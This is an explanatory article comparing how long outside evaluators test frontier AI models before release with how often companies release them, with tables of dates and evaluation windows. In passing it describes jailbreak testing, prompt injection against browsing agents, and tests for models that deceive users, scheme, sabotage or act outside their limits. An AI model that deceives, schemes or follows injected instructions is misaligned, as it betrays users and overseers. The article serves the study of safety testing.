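# How long AI companies test models for safety before release, compared with how often they release them

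## What safety review takes place before a model is released?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangers before releasing it to the public. They check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives users or acts outside the limits set for it. They also test how hard it is to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Company staff do most of this work, and outside organisations do the rest, usually close to the launch date.

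*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government's 2023 guidance, argues for testing models more than once because new capabilities and risks can appear both during development and after deployment. Companies now release models every few weeks or months. This release cadence can be measured for one developer or for the whole industry. A fast cadence doesn't necessarily mean short tests, since a company can review several models at once, but the same testers then have little time between models.

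### From checkpoint to system card

A developer trains a large model over weeks or months and saves copies along the way, called checkpoints or, in some companies' documents, "snapshots". Late in training, the developer turns the raw model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The developer often also keeps a "helpful-only" version, which has not been taught to refuse and answers nearly anything.

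Testing begins during training, on copies of the model called snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes evaluating several snapshots during training. The company then judges the risk from the release candidate, the version it means to ship, and the trend across the earlier snapshots.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Automated tests need the fewest resources, because staff can repeat them on every checkpoint. Other tests need human participants. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Anthropic also ran a tabletop exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts graded the plans. For some models that do not push the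 frontier, Anthropic leaves out the most laborious tests because it considers them unlikely to change the assessment. OpenAI also starts with the tests that need fewer resources. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it sets scores in advance that signal a possible new level of risk, then uses expert testers and outside evaluations to check the results.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model to show the most it can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the aims that company policies share. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world, and more testing time can only raise that bound.

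Testers want the helpful-only version because refusals interfere with elicitation. As a result, a single document can report results from different checkpoints. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several biology results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which it considered representative, and ran another group of biology tests on the final version.

Safeguards are the refusals that developers train into a model, plus the filters and monitoring they place around it. Testers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. OpenAI uses the term only for attacks on safeguards, and calls sessions in which specialists explore what a model knows "subject-matter expert probing". Anthropic calls both red-teaming.

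A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Attackers most want a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two ways of testing for jailbreaks with automated attackers. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts. The other uses attackers that read each answer and adjust over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of getting through, the model would withstand all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand a run of 100 only about 37% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. Still, a robustness score means little without the number of attempts, which depends partly on the time available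 for testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model, the company also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they remain blocked.

Testers from outside the developer join while much of this is under way. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long they take a human. Apollo Research looks for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and its list of past work, *Scheming research*, includes tests on pre-release checkpoints. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, builds tests of virology knowledge. Irregular, a security company, assesses hacking ability, and Gray Swan makes automated red-teaming tools. Two more testers are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government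 evals* (2026) lists both among the organisations that OpenAI and other companies allow to test models before deployment.

An evaluator's tests are limited by the access the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, a tester sends prompts and reads the output. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain it, and "white-box" access opens the internals fully. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gives outside testers early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. When repeating its experiments would take more computing infrastructure than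 outsiders have, it sometimes asks them only to review its methods.

The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about the work. So OpenAI has reviewed some of what the public knows about outside testing of its models, including how long the testing lasted. OpenAI offers to pay the testers, but payment never depends on their results.

One newer arrangement has no obvious start or finish. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site within OpenAI.

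By this time the developer's own staff may already be using the model. This use inside the company, called internal deployment, often comes before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass tests of alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) before staff could use it, and then restricted its use for an initial period. Problems that staff find in their daily work become evidence for the release review.

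Most of these steps overlap. Capability tests run on early checkpoints during training, outside evaluators work alongside the company's own testers, and engineers adjust the filters as results come in. Staff can draft the published account at the same time. Only the last steps have a fixed order, because the company must produce a release candidate before anyone can test it, and whoever decides on release needs the test results first.

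Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. They judge residual risk, the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. The company adds protections or holds the model back if that risk is too high; otherwise, staff record why it is acceptable and under what conditions their reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That month the company also denied having disbanded the team behind the framework, saying that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed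 catastrophic model risks* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argued for structured safety documentation much earlier, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which some call a model card, reporting its safety tests and their results. As *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) explains, publication lets outsiders check the methods as well as the conclusions. Anthropic publishes a card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. Developers can also revise a card after launch. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month.

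A staged release has more than one possible release date, because the developer gives the model to a limited group first and widens access later. According to its launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI offered the model to a limited number of organisations on the first day and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Anyone measuring the time before release has to choose which of those dates to use.

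### The model and the product around it

People usually use a model through a product that adds filters and standing instructions. The model may also control a web browser or a coding agent that edits files and runs commands, with permissions determining what it may access or change. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights (the numbers that training produces) but different safeguards. A finding about what the underlying model can do therefore applies to both, but a finding about Fable's filters may not hold for Mythos.

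Evaluators test a model by sending it many prompts and grading the answers. A flaw usually appears in only a fraction of the answers, so evaluators find rarer flaws by collecting more samples or writing cleverer prompts. OpenAI runs many of these tests with the production filters switched off, because it wants the model itself to meet a standard. Those scores therefore measure only one layer of protection, the model itself.

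Product testing looks more like ordinary software security. Testers check whether a browsing agent will obey instructions hidden in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic tests for this separately in coding, computer use and the browser. Testers also check whether a coding agent asks before it deletes a file, and whether it can reach files outside its workspace. Some of these weaknesses lie in the model's judgment. Others are bugs in the surrounding code, which people find by reading the code or attacking the finished interface, and which engineers can patch without retraining the model. An evaluator with access only to the bare model, even for a month, would not find a bug in the browser extension.

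A post-launch flaw is a safeguard failure, security hole or harmful behaviour that becomes known only after release. Hurried model testing can be blamed for such a flaw only if a longer test could have exposed it. Some risks are deliberately left out of most pre-release tests. OpenAI, for example, holds that monitoring after deployment deals better with many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, than testing a model beforehand.

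### Lead time, evaluation window and hours of effort

Accounts of pre-release testing confuse three quantities. Lead time is the number of calendar days from an evaluator's first access to the model to its public release. The evaluation window is the period before release when the evaluator tests the model. Hours of effort are the working hours people put into the testing.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an outside evaluator access to a model on day 1. On day 4, the developer sends a replacement checkpoint, which it later releases. It wants results by the morning of day 9 and launches on day 14. The evaluator has two testers, who each work eight hours every day.

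| Quantity | Days counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Day 1 to day 14 | 13 days, or "two weeks" |
| Evaluation window, both checkpoints | Days 1 to 8 | 8 days |
| Evaluation window, final version only | Days 4 to 8 | 5 days |
| Hours of effort, both checkpoints | 2 testers × 8 days × 8 hours | 128 hours |
| Hours of effort, final version only | 2 testers × 5 days × 8 hours | 80 hours |

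A statement that the evaluator had "two weeks' access" would be true, even though outside testers would have had only five days with the released model. If day 1 is a Monday and the testers take the weekend off, those five days include only three working days, or a combined 48 hours of work.

The testers can still use the first three days to get their tools running and learn which prompts work. Some of the early results may also carry over if the two checkpoints differ only slightly, but the testers have to repeat tests to find out, which leaves less time for new ones. After the deadline, the developer reads the results, fixes what it can and makes its decision. If it retrains the model on day 11 in response to a finding, it will launch a version that no outsider has tested.

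Giving outside evaluators earlier access lengthens the lead time but does not necessarily give them more time with the final version. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators had from less than a week to more than 20 business days to do their work. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The researchers also warn that a model can change so much in that time that the version tested no longer resembles the one released to the public.

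Total hours can also mislead, because they don't show how many days the testing lasted. Ten testers working for two days put in as many hours as two testers working for ten days, but they cannot wait for a week-long experiment to finish or come back on day 8 with a better idea. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they compare short and long time frames, so more days always mean more expert hours. In practice, an evaluator with three models to test in the same month may not be able to keep two people on each.

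## How often do AI companies release new models?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship model about every two months, with smaller models in between. Together, the large developers released one about once a week. Published figures vary widely, mostly because people define a release differently.

### Cadence across the industry

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. He left out image, video and embedding models, and counted models that a company launched on the same day as one release. Across all seven companies combined, the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026, up to 16 July. He overlooked Meta's Muse Spark models, but adding them would shorten the 2026 average by less than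 a day.

Other counts use different rules for what to include. Berjikly's *Still So Early* covers only three developers, while Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers 223 public language models from ten developers. Software generated the Keenable report from a third-party tracker, so it is best read as an illustration of a very inclusive rule.

| Count | Rule | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
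|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Flagships, seven developers, average | 38 days | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Berjikly | Major releases, three developers, average | 51 days | not given | not given | 15 |
| Keenable | Public language models, ten developers, average | 17.4 days | 6.6 | 4.3 | about 4, to July |

Segreto's average of 29 days for 2024 could include very uneven gaps between releases. For example, gaps of 5, 5, 10, 60 and 65 days average 29 days, but their median is 10. Releases did cluster in early 2024. Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, noted that four companies had each released a model near or above GPT-4's level within four weeks.

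Releases continued to cluster in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers new models that SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI released between 8 and 16 July. An annual average does not show that an evaluator who works for several of these companies can go from a quiet month to four models at once.

### One developer's cadence

The industry figure is a poor guide to how much time any one company has for its own reviews, because OpenAI's safety staff, for example, don't have to test Meta's models. If seven companies each release a flagship every 56 days, and their launches are evenly spread, a new flagship appears every eight days.

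Segreto attributes much of the industry's acceleration to more companies joining the race. His own figures suggest that this mattered less after 2024. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Anthropic's releases became four times as frequent and OpenAI's about three times, compared with 3.6 times for the industry as a whole.

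Reviewing several models at once takes more people. If every review lasts *D* days and a new model arrives every *G* days, the average number of models under review is *D*/*G*. The EU's code of practice uses a period of 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. If reviews took 28 days, one team would have had a model to review about a quarter of the time at Anthropic's 2024 pace and almost constantly at its 2026 pace. An outside evaluator that took on every flagship in Segreto's count would have had three or four under review at any moment.

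The next table follows a narrower rule than Segreto's. It includes new versions of each company's leading general-purpose models, starting from the first public launch or preview. It leaves out small and coding-only models, updates that kept the same name, Google's Flash series, and cheaper models that a company placed below an existing flagship. Brackets show the number of days since that company's previous entry.

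| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | Claude 1, 14 Mar 2023 | Gemini 1.0, 6 Dec 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 6 Nov 2023 (237) | Claude 2, 11 Jul 2023 (119) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 Feb 2024 (71) |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 (189) | Claude 2.1, 21 Nov 2023 (133) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb 2025 (356) |
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 (122) | Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar 2024 (104) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 (48) |
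| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 (168) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun 2024 (108) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 (238) |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 (48) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 (249) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 (93) |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 (113) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 (87) | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct 2026 (236) |
| GPT-5.1, 13 Nov 2025 (98) | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 (75) | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 Nov 2026 (36) |
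| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 (28) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 (55) | |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 (84) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 (56) | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 (49) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 (73) | |
| GPT-5.6, 9 Jul 2026 (77) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 (70) | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 (56) | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 (42) | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 (75) | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 (12) | |
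| | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 (84) | |
| | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 (69) | |

The Anthropic dates from September 2025 to September 2026 come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the Gemini dates from November 2025 to October 2026 come from Google's developer changelog (2026). The date for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Most OpenAI dates up to April 2026 come from the model database of Epoch AI, a research group, and the July date comes from mtslive's *7/9*. The remaining dates are launch dates.

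OpenAI's average gap between flagship releases was 156 days in 2024, 91 in 2025 and 68 in 2026, counting each gap in the year it ended. Anthropic's averages were 106, 104 and 58 days. Both companies sped up, but neither releases a flagship every month. OpenAI also released models numbered GPT-6.1 between the last two entries in its column, and its 2026 average falls to 57 days if that version counts as a flagship.

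Segreto's figures for Anthropic are much shorter, apparently because of which models and gaps he counted. His 2026 figure of 29 days is exactly the average gap in the release notes between six launches, from Opus 4.6 on 5 February to Sonnet 5 on 30 June, so he seems to have counted the mid-priced Sonnet models as flagships. He also seems to have left out the 73 days before Opus 4.6 because that gap began in 2025. Including it would raise the average to 36 days. His 2025 figure of 55 days is correct only if Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, is counted. Without it, the average is 68 days.

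Segreto's broader count has some merit for judging safety review, though, because Sonnet and Haiku need testing too. Anthropic launched eight Claude models between 5 February and 1 September 2026, an average of one every 30 days. That rate is closer to its testers' workload than the time between flagship releases is.

A short gap between releases does not show that a company rushed, either. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8, but it built Fable 5's safeguards to pass queries on some topics to Opus 4.8, so it must have been preparing the two models together. The reviews before each launch could have lasted much longer than 12 days.

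How often Google releases models depends greatly on which ones are counted. Its entries in the table show a gap of 236 days in 2026, but during that gap it released four models in its smaller, cheaper Flash series, on 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September, at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company had expected to release its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. The Wall Street Journal, which Shao cites, reported that Google discarded candidate models because they improved too little on Flash. Flash models also need less computing power to modify, so several teams can test changes in parallel. In July, Google announced a move to almost monthly releases and updates, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*.

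Staged releases also make release dates ambiguous. DemandSphere (2026), which tracks model launches, reports that Gemini 4 Argon reached vetted cybersecurity defenders on 30 September, 13 days before the general release in the table. Using the earlier date would shorten the gap before Argon to 223 days and lengthen the gap after it to 49 days.

### Which companies are speeding up?

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing products and models faster, while other labs were not. He thought this might be a sign that AI was helping the two companies build new models. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) examined major releases since early 2023 and supported his observation, finding that two labs were accelerating and three weren't.

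The analysis counted each company's releases over a rolling four-quarter window. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had six releases, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Over the period studied, Anthropic's rate roughly tripled, OpenAI's more than doubled and DeepSeek's held steady.

The finding about Anthropic and OpenAI fits the dates in the table, but the other findings are weaker. The figure of zero for Meta is wrong, since Epoch AI's database lists Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Google's release pace was nearly flat through 2025 but rose sharply in the last quarter of the data, and Google then released three more Flash models and the first Gemini 4 models by mid-November. With four to six releases per company, one disputed model can change the ranking. SwiftAlerts says that it excluded "point releases", yet it counted GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the distinction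 was hard to apply consistently even within one analysis.

SwiftAlerts cautions that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would also speed up releases. Segreto adds that part of the speed-up came from companies no longer saving every improvement for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. Since July, the gaps between releases in the leading model lines have not kept shrinking as they did before. Anthropic's last two gaps between flagship releases were 84 and 69 days, up from 55 and 56 days in autumn 2025.

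### How long a model stays in front

Another measure of pace is how long the best model stays the best. Epoch AI ranks models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next 17 models to lead, through June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

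This is the source of the often repeated "seven weeks", including in the headline of The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The figure measures how long a model stays in the lead, not the time between one company's releases. A company can also replace its own leading model. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini after 96 days, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 after 61. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if its estimated score is higher at all, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

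Large improvements in AI models are rarer than new releases. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis of the Artificial Analysis catalogue, found about two new models every three days from the major labs, with no upward trend since November 2025. Jumps of at least three points in the top score on the Artificial Analysis index came a median of three and a half months apart. A company that reserved its heaviest testing for changes of that size would have had much more time for it than the number of launches suggests.

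### Minor versions and the case for lighter review

Tracking sites that list every variant report much higher counts. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* listed 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days, while the table above shows only two or three flagships in any 180-day period of 2026. Many of the extra entries are sizes and specialised versions of a model the company had already announced.

Counting a single update can change the measured gap between releases. Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 without giving it a new number. The table omits it, which leaves a gap of 249 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but counting it splits that gap into 124 and 125 days. Segreto's 116-day average for 2024 fits only if he counted it. More frequent launches can also "mechanically" look like faster progress, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats its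 analysis with only the main numbered releases, and again with scores interpolated between releases.

There is a reasonable case for reviewing a small update less heavily, because testers already have their tools running, know where the last version was weak, and can concentrate on what changed. Such an update may keep the same base model (the raw model) and add only post-training (the later training that turns it into an assistant). According to AI Central, the GPT-5 versions before GPT-5.5 were made this way, and GPT-5.5 was the first base model OpenAI had trained from scratch since GPT-4.5.

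But a version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.2, released 28 days later on what AI Central describes as the same base model, scored 153.8. The move to a new base model, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, added only 2.4 points. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, so we can't be sure which gain was larger. Still, post-training alone can evidently raise capability by as much as a new base model does. Refusals also come from post-training, so an update may change a model's safeguards even if its abilities stay the same.

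Small improvements also add up. If a company required a full review only when a model scored at least four points above its immediate predecessor, none of the steps from GPT-5 through GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 would have triggered one, although the total rise was 6.2 points in seven months. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed model would catch these gradual gains.

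## How much time have outside evaluators had?

Where figures have been published, each outside evaluator usually had about a week to test a model before its release. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while METR had three weeks with GPT-5. Most models released since May 2026 have no confirmed figure.

### Published figures up to April 2026

The fullest list of testing times is in miclchen's Substack post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' own reports. The list may contain errors, because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked and corrected it. At least one attribution looks wrong, since the post credits "Stein et al." with a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appears word for word in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues.

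Other sources support some of the entries. In its post on GPT-4.5, which Longterm Wiki has copied, METR confirms that it got access a week before the release. Charnock and colleagues also put the time for Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week. They add that outside evaluators had one week of access to Claude Sonnet 4, a model the Substack post leaves out.

The other rows in the table are based on miclchen's quotations from the documents in the last column. Most of the lead times are the release date minus the date the evaluator got access or began testing.

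| Model and release date | Evaluator | Lead time | Evaluation window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | METR report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | METR | not given | about a week | METR report |
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | 7 days at most | System card, METR post |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 Apr 2025 | METR | not given | 15 days or three weeks | System card, METR report |
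| Claude Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | not named | not given | a week at most | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | 28 days | three weeks | METR report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | under a week | System card, Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | not given | under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 Nov 2025 | METR | 15 days | two weeks | METR report |
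| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | at least 11 days | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | not given | one week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | not given | 3 working days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | not given | one week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days | under 12 days | System card, Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | at least 21 days | 8 days | System card |

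The two figures for o3 may describe the same period. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, which contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, the figures differ by almost a week.

The length of a single evaluation can also reasonably be measured in more than one way. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and shared preliminary findings ten days later, on 14 November. OpenAI launched the model on 19 November. METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks, which is close to the full time between first access and launch.

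These dates also show how long developers had to act on what they learned from the tests. OpenAI launched o1-preview three days after METR stopped testing it, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 four days after UK AISI stopped testing. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after METR's preliminary results, and GPT-5 six days after. That is long enough to adjust a filter or postpone a launch, but probably too short to retrain a model and have outsiders test it again. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-5.5 two weeks before launch, which left more time to make changes.

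Several evaluators tested versions that the public never used. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI received an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within its eight days. The times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long evaluators had with the final version, and some may have had no time with it at all.

The entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the least certain, so the calculations below leave it out. METR wrote that it did most of the work in one week, but it published the report 39 days after the model's release, so that week may have come after the release.

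### Longer campaigns and hours of work

OpenAI's early red-teaming campaigns lasted much longer than any of these tests. According to miclchen, the company began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not publish how long they had access. For GPT-4o, red-teamers worked with snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024, including about two and a half months before the launch on 13 May.

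In a ten-week testing campaign, each evaluator may work for less than ten weeks. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is unusually clear about this, says that outside groups had access for "a number of weeks", with some working full-time and others one to three days a week. The groups tested a checkpoint from February 2024, and Google first previewed the model on 15 February, so they probably did much of the work after the preview.

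Hours of effort are the figure published least often. One exception is the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, in which the security company Trajectory Labs reports spending 74 hours attacking the model's safeguards. That would take one person just over nine eight-hour days, or five people less than two days. For Opus 4.5, CAISI's one-week window included at least two or three days of red-teaming, but the number of people involved is not public. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks but, as miclchen points out, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and not an independent evaluator.

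### The window as a share of the release gap

The next table shows the outside evaluation window as a percentage of the release cycle, measured as the days since the developer's previous main release, for the ten models with a usable figure. For example, UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 in a 56-day cycle, or 14%. The table uses calendar days, and where several evaluators tested a Claude model, it uses UK AISI's window.

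| Model | Evaluation window | Days since previous main release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6 days | 122 | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 | 168 | 4% |
| o3 | 15 to 21 | 48 | 31% to 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 87 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 113 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 7 | 55 | under 13% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 14 | 104 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 56 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 5 | 73 | 4% to 7% |
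| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 49 | 16% |

The range for Opus 4.6 allows for a weekend, since three working days can take up to five calendar days. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a coding model, so the table measures its gap from GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 only a week before the coding model, and using that gap would make the share 200%. METR was already testing the coding model when GPT-5.1 came out.

The new model was still in training for much of the gap between releases, so a share of 14% does not mean that Anthropic had a finished model to hand over for the other 86% of the time. A higher share is also not necessarily better. Eight days is 14% of a 56-day cycle and 29% of a 28-day cycle, but the evaluator has eight days in both. The ratio is more useful as a measure of an evaluator's workload.

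### Did the windows shrink?

Outside evaluators' testing windows varied in length, but the published figures do not show them shrinking. Of the ten models, the first five released had a median window of 7 days, and the last five had a median of 8. Over the same period, the median gap between releases fell from 113 days to 56. If windows had shrunk in proportion, the later median would have been three or four days, and only Opus 4.6 had a window that short. Because the gaps halved while the windows stayed about the same, the median share of the gap available for testing rose from 8% to 13%.

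Ten cases are too few to support much more than that, especially since the evaluators changed. METR tested at least four of the first five models but only one of the last five. It is fairer to compare tests by the same evaluator of the same company's models. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days for o1-preview to 7 for GPT-4.5, at least 15 for o3 and about 21 for GPT-5, then fell to 14 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had under a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is steep, but three tests are too few to establish a trend.

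Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators still get "days rather than weeks", but noted that some recent evaluations had run longer. The table fits that description. Only METR's three later tests of OpenAI models lasted two weeks or more, and none of the ten windows reached the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its launch but spent only three weeks on the evaluation.

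### Models released since May 2026

For newer models it is often possible to name the outside evaluators but not to say how long they had.

| Model | Release date | Known outside evaluators before release | Evaluation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | METR, UK AISI, Andon Labs | no confirmed figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 Jun (limited), 9 Jul (general) | METR | METR's report gives none |
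| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sep | METR, Trajectory Labs | 74 hours of effort by Trajectory Labs; no confirmed number of days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep | UK AISI, Gray Swan | no confirmed figure |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep | METR | no confirmed figure |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct | none confirmed | no confirmed figure |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov | none confirmed | no confirmed figure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov | none confirmed | no confirmed figure |
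| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 Nov | none confirmed | no confirmed figure |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of an evaluator not reporting how much time it had. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It does not state when access began or how long the work took, although METR had reported this for o1-preview, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

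METR dated its report 26 June, the same day that OpenAI gave the model to a group of "trusted partners", according to R&D World. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day of the general release. METR therefore had access more than 13 days before the general release, though the testing itself may have taken only a few days.

Confidentiality alone doesn't explain why METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't give the length of its evaluation. METR worked under the same non-disclosure and review terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that earlier report does give a duration. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the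 evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Anthropic's disclosure has also been uneven. Its cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave dates or durations for UK AISI's work. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on external testing but does not specify how long the evaluators had.

METR is also publishing its own reports less often. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine METR evaluation reports from 2025 but only two from 2026, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR tested more models than that, since Anthropic cites METR's findings on both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Readers learn about those tests mainly from Anthropic's summaries.

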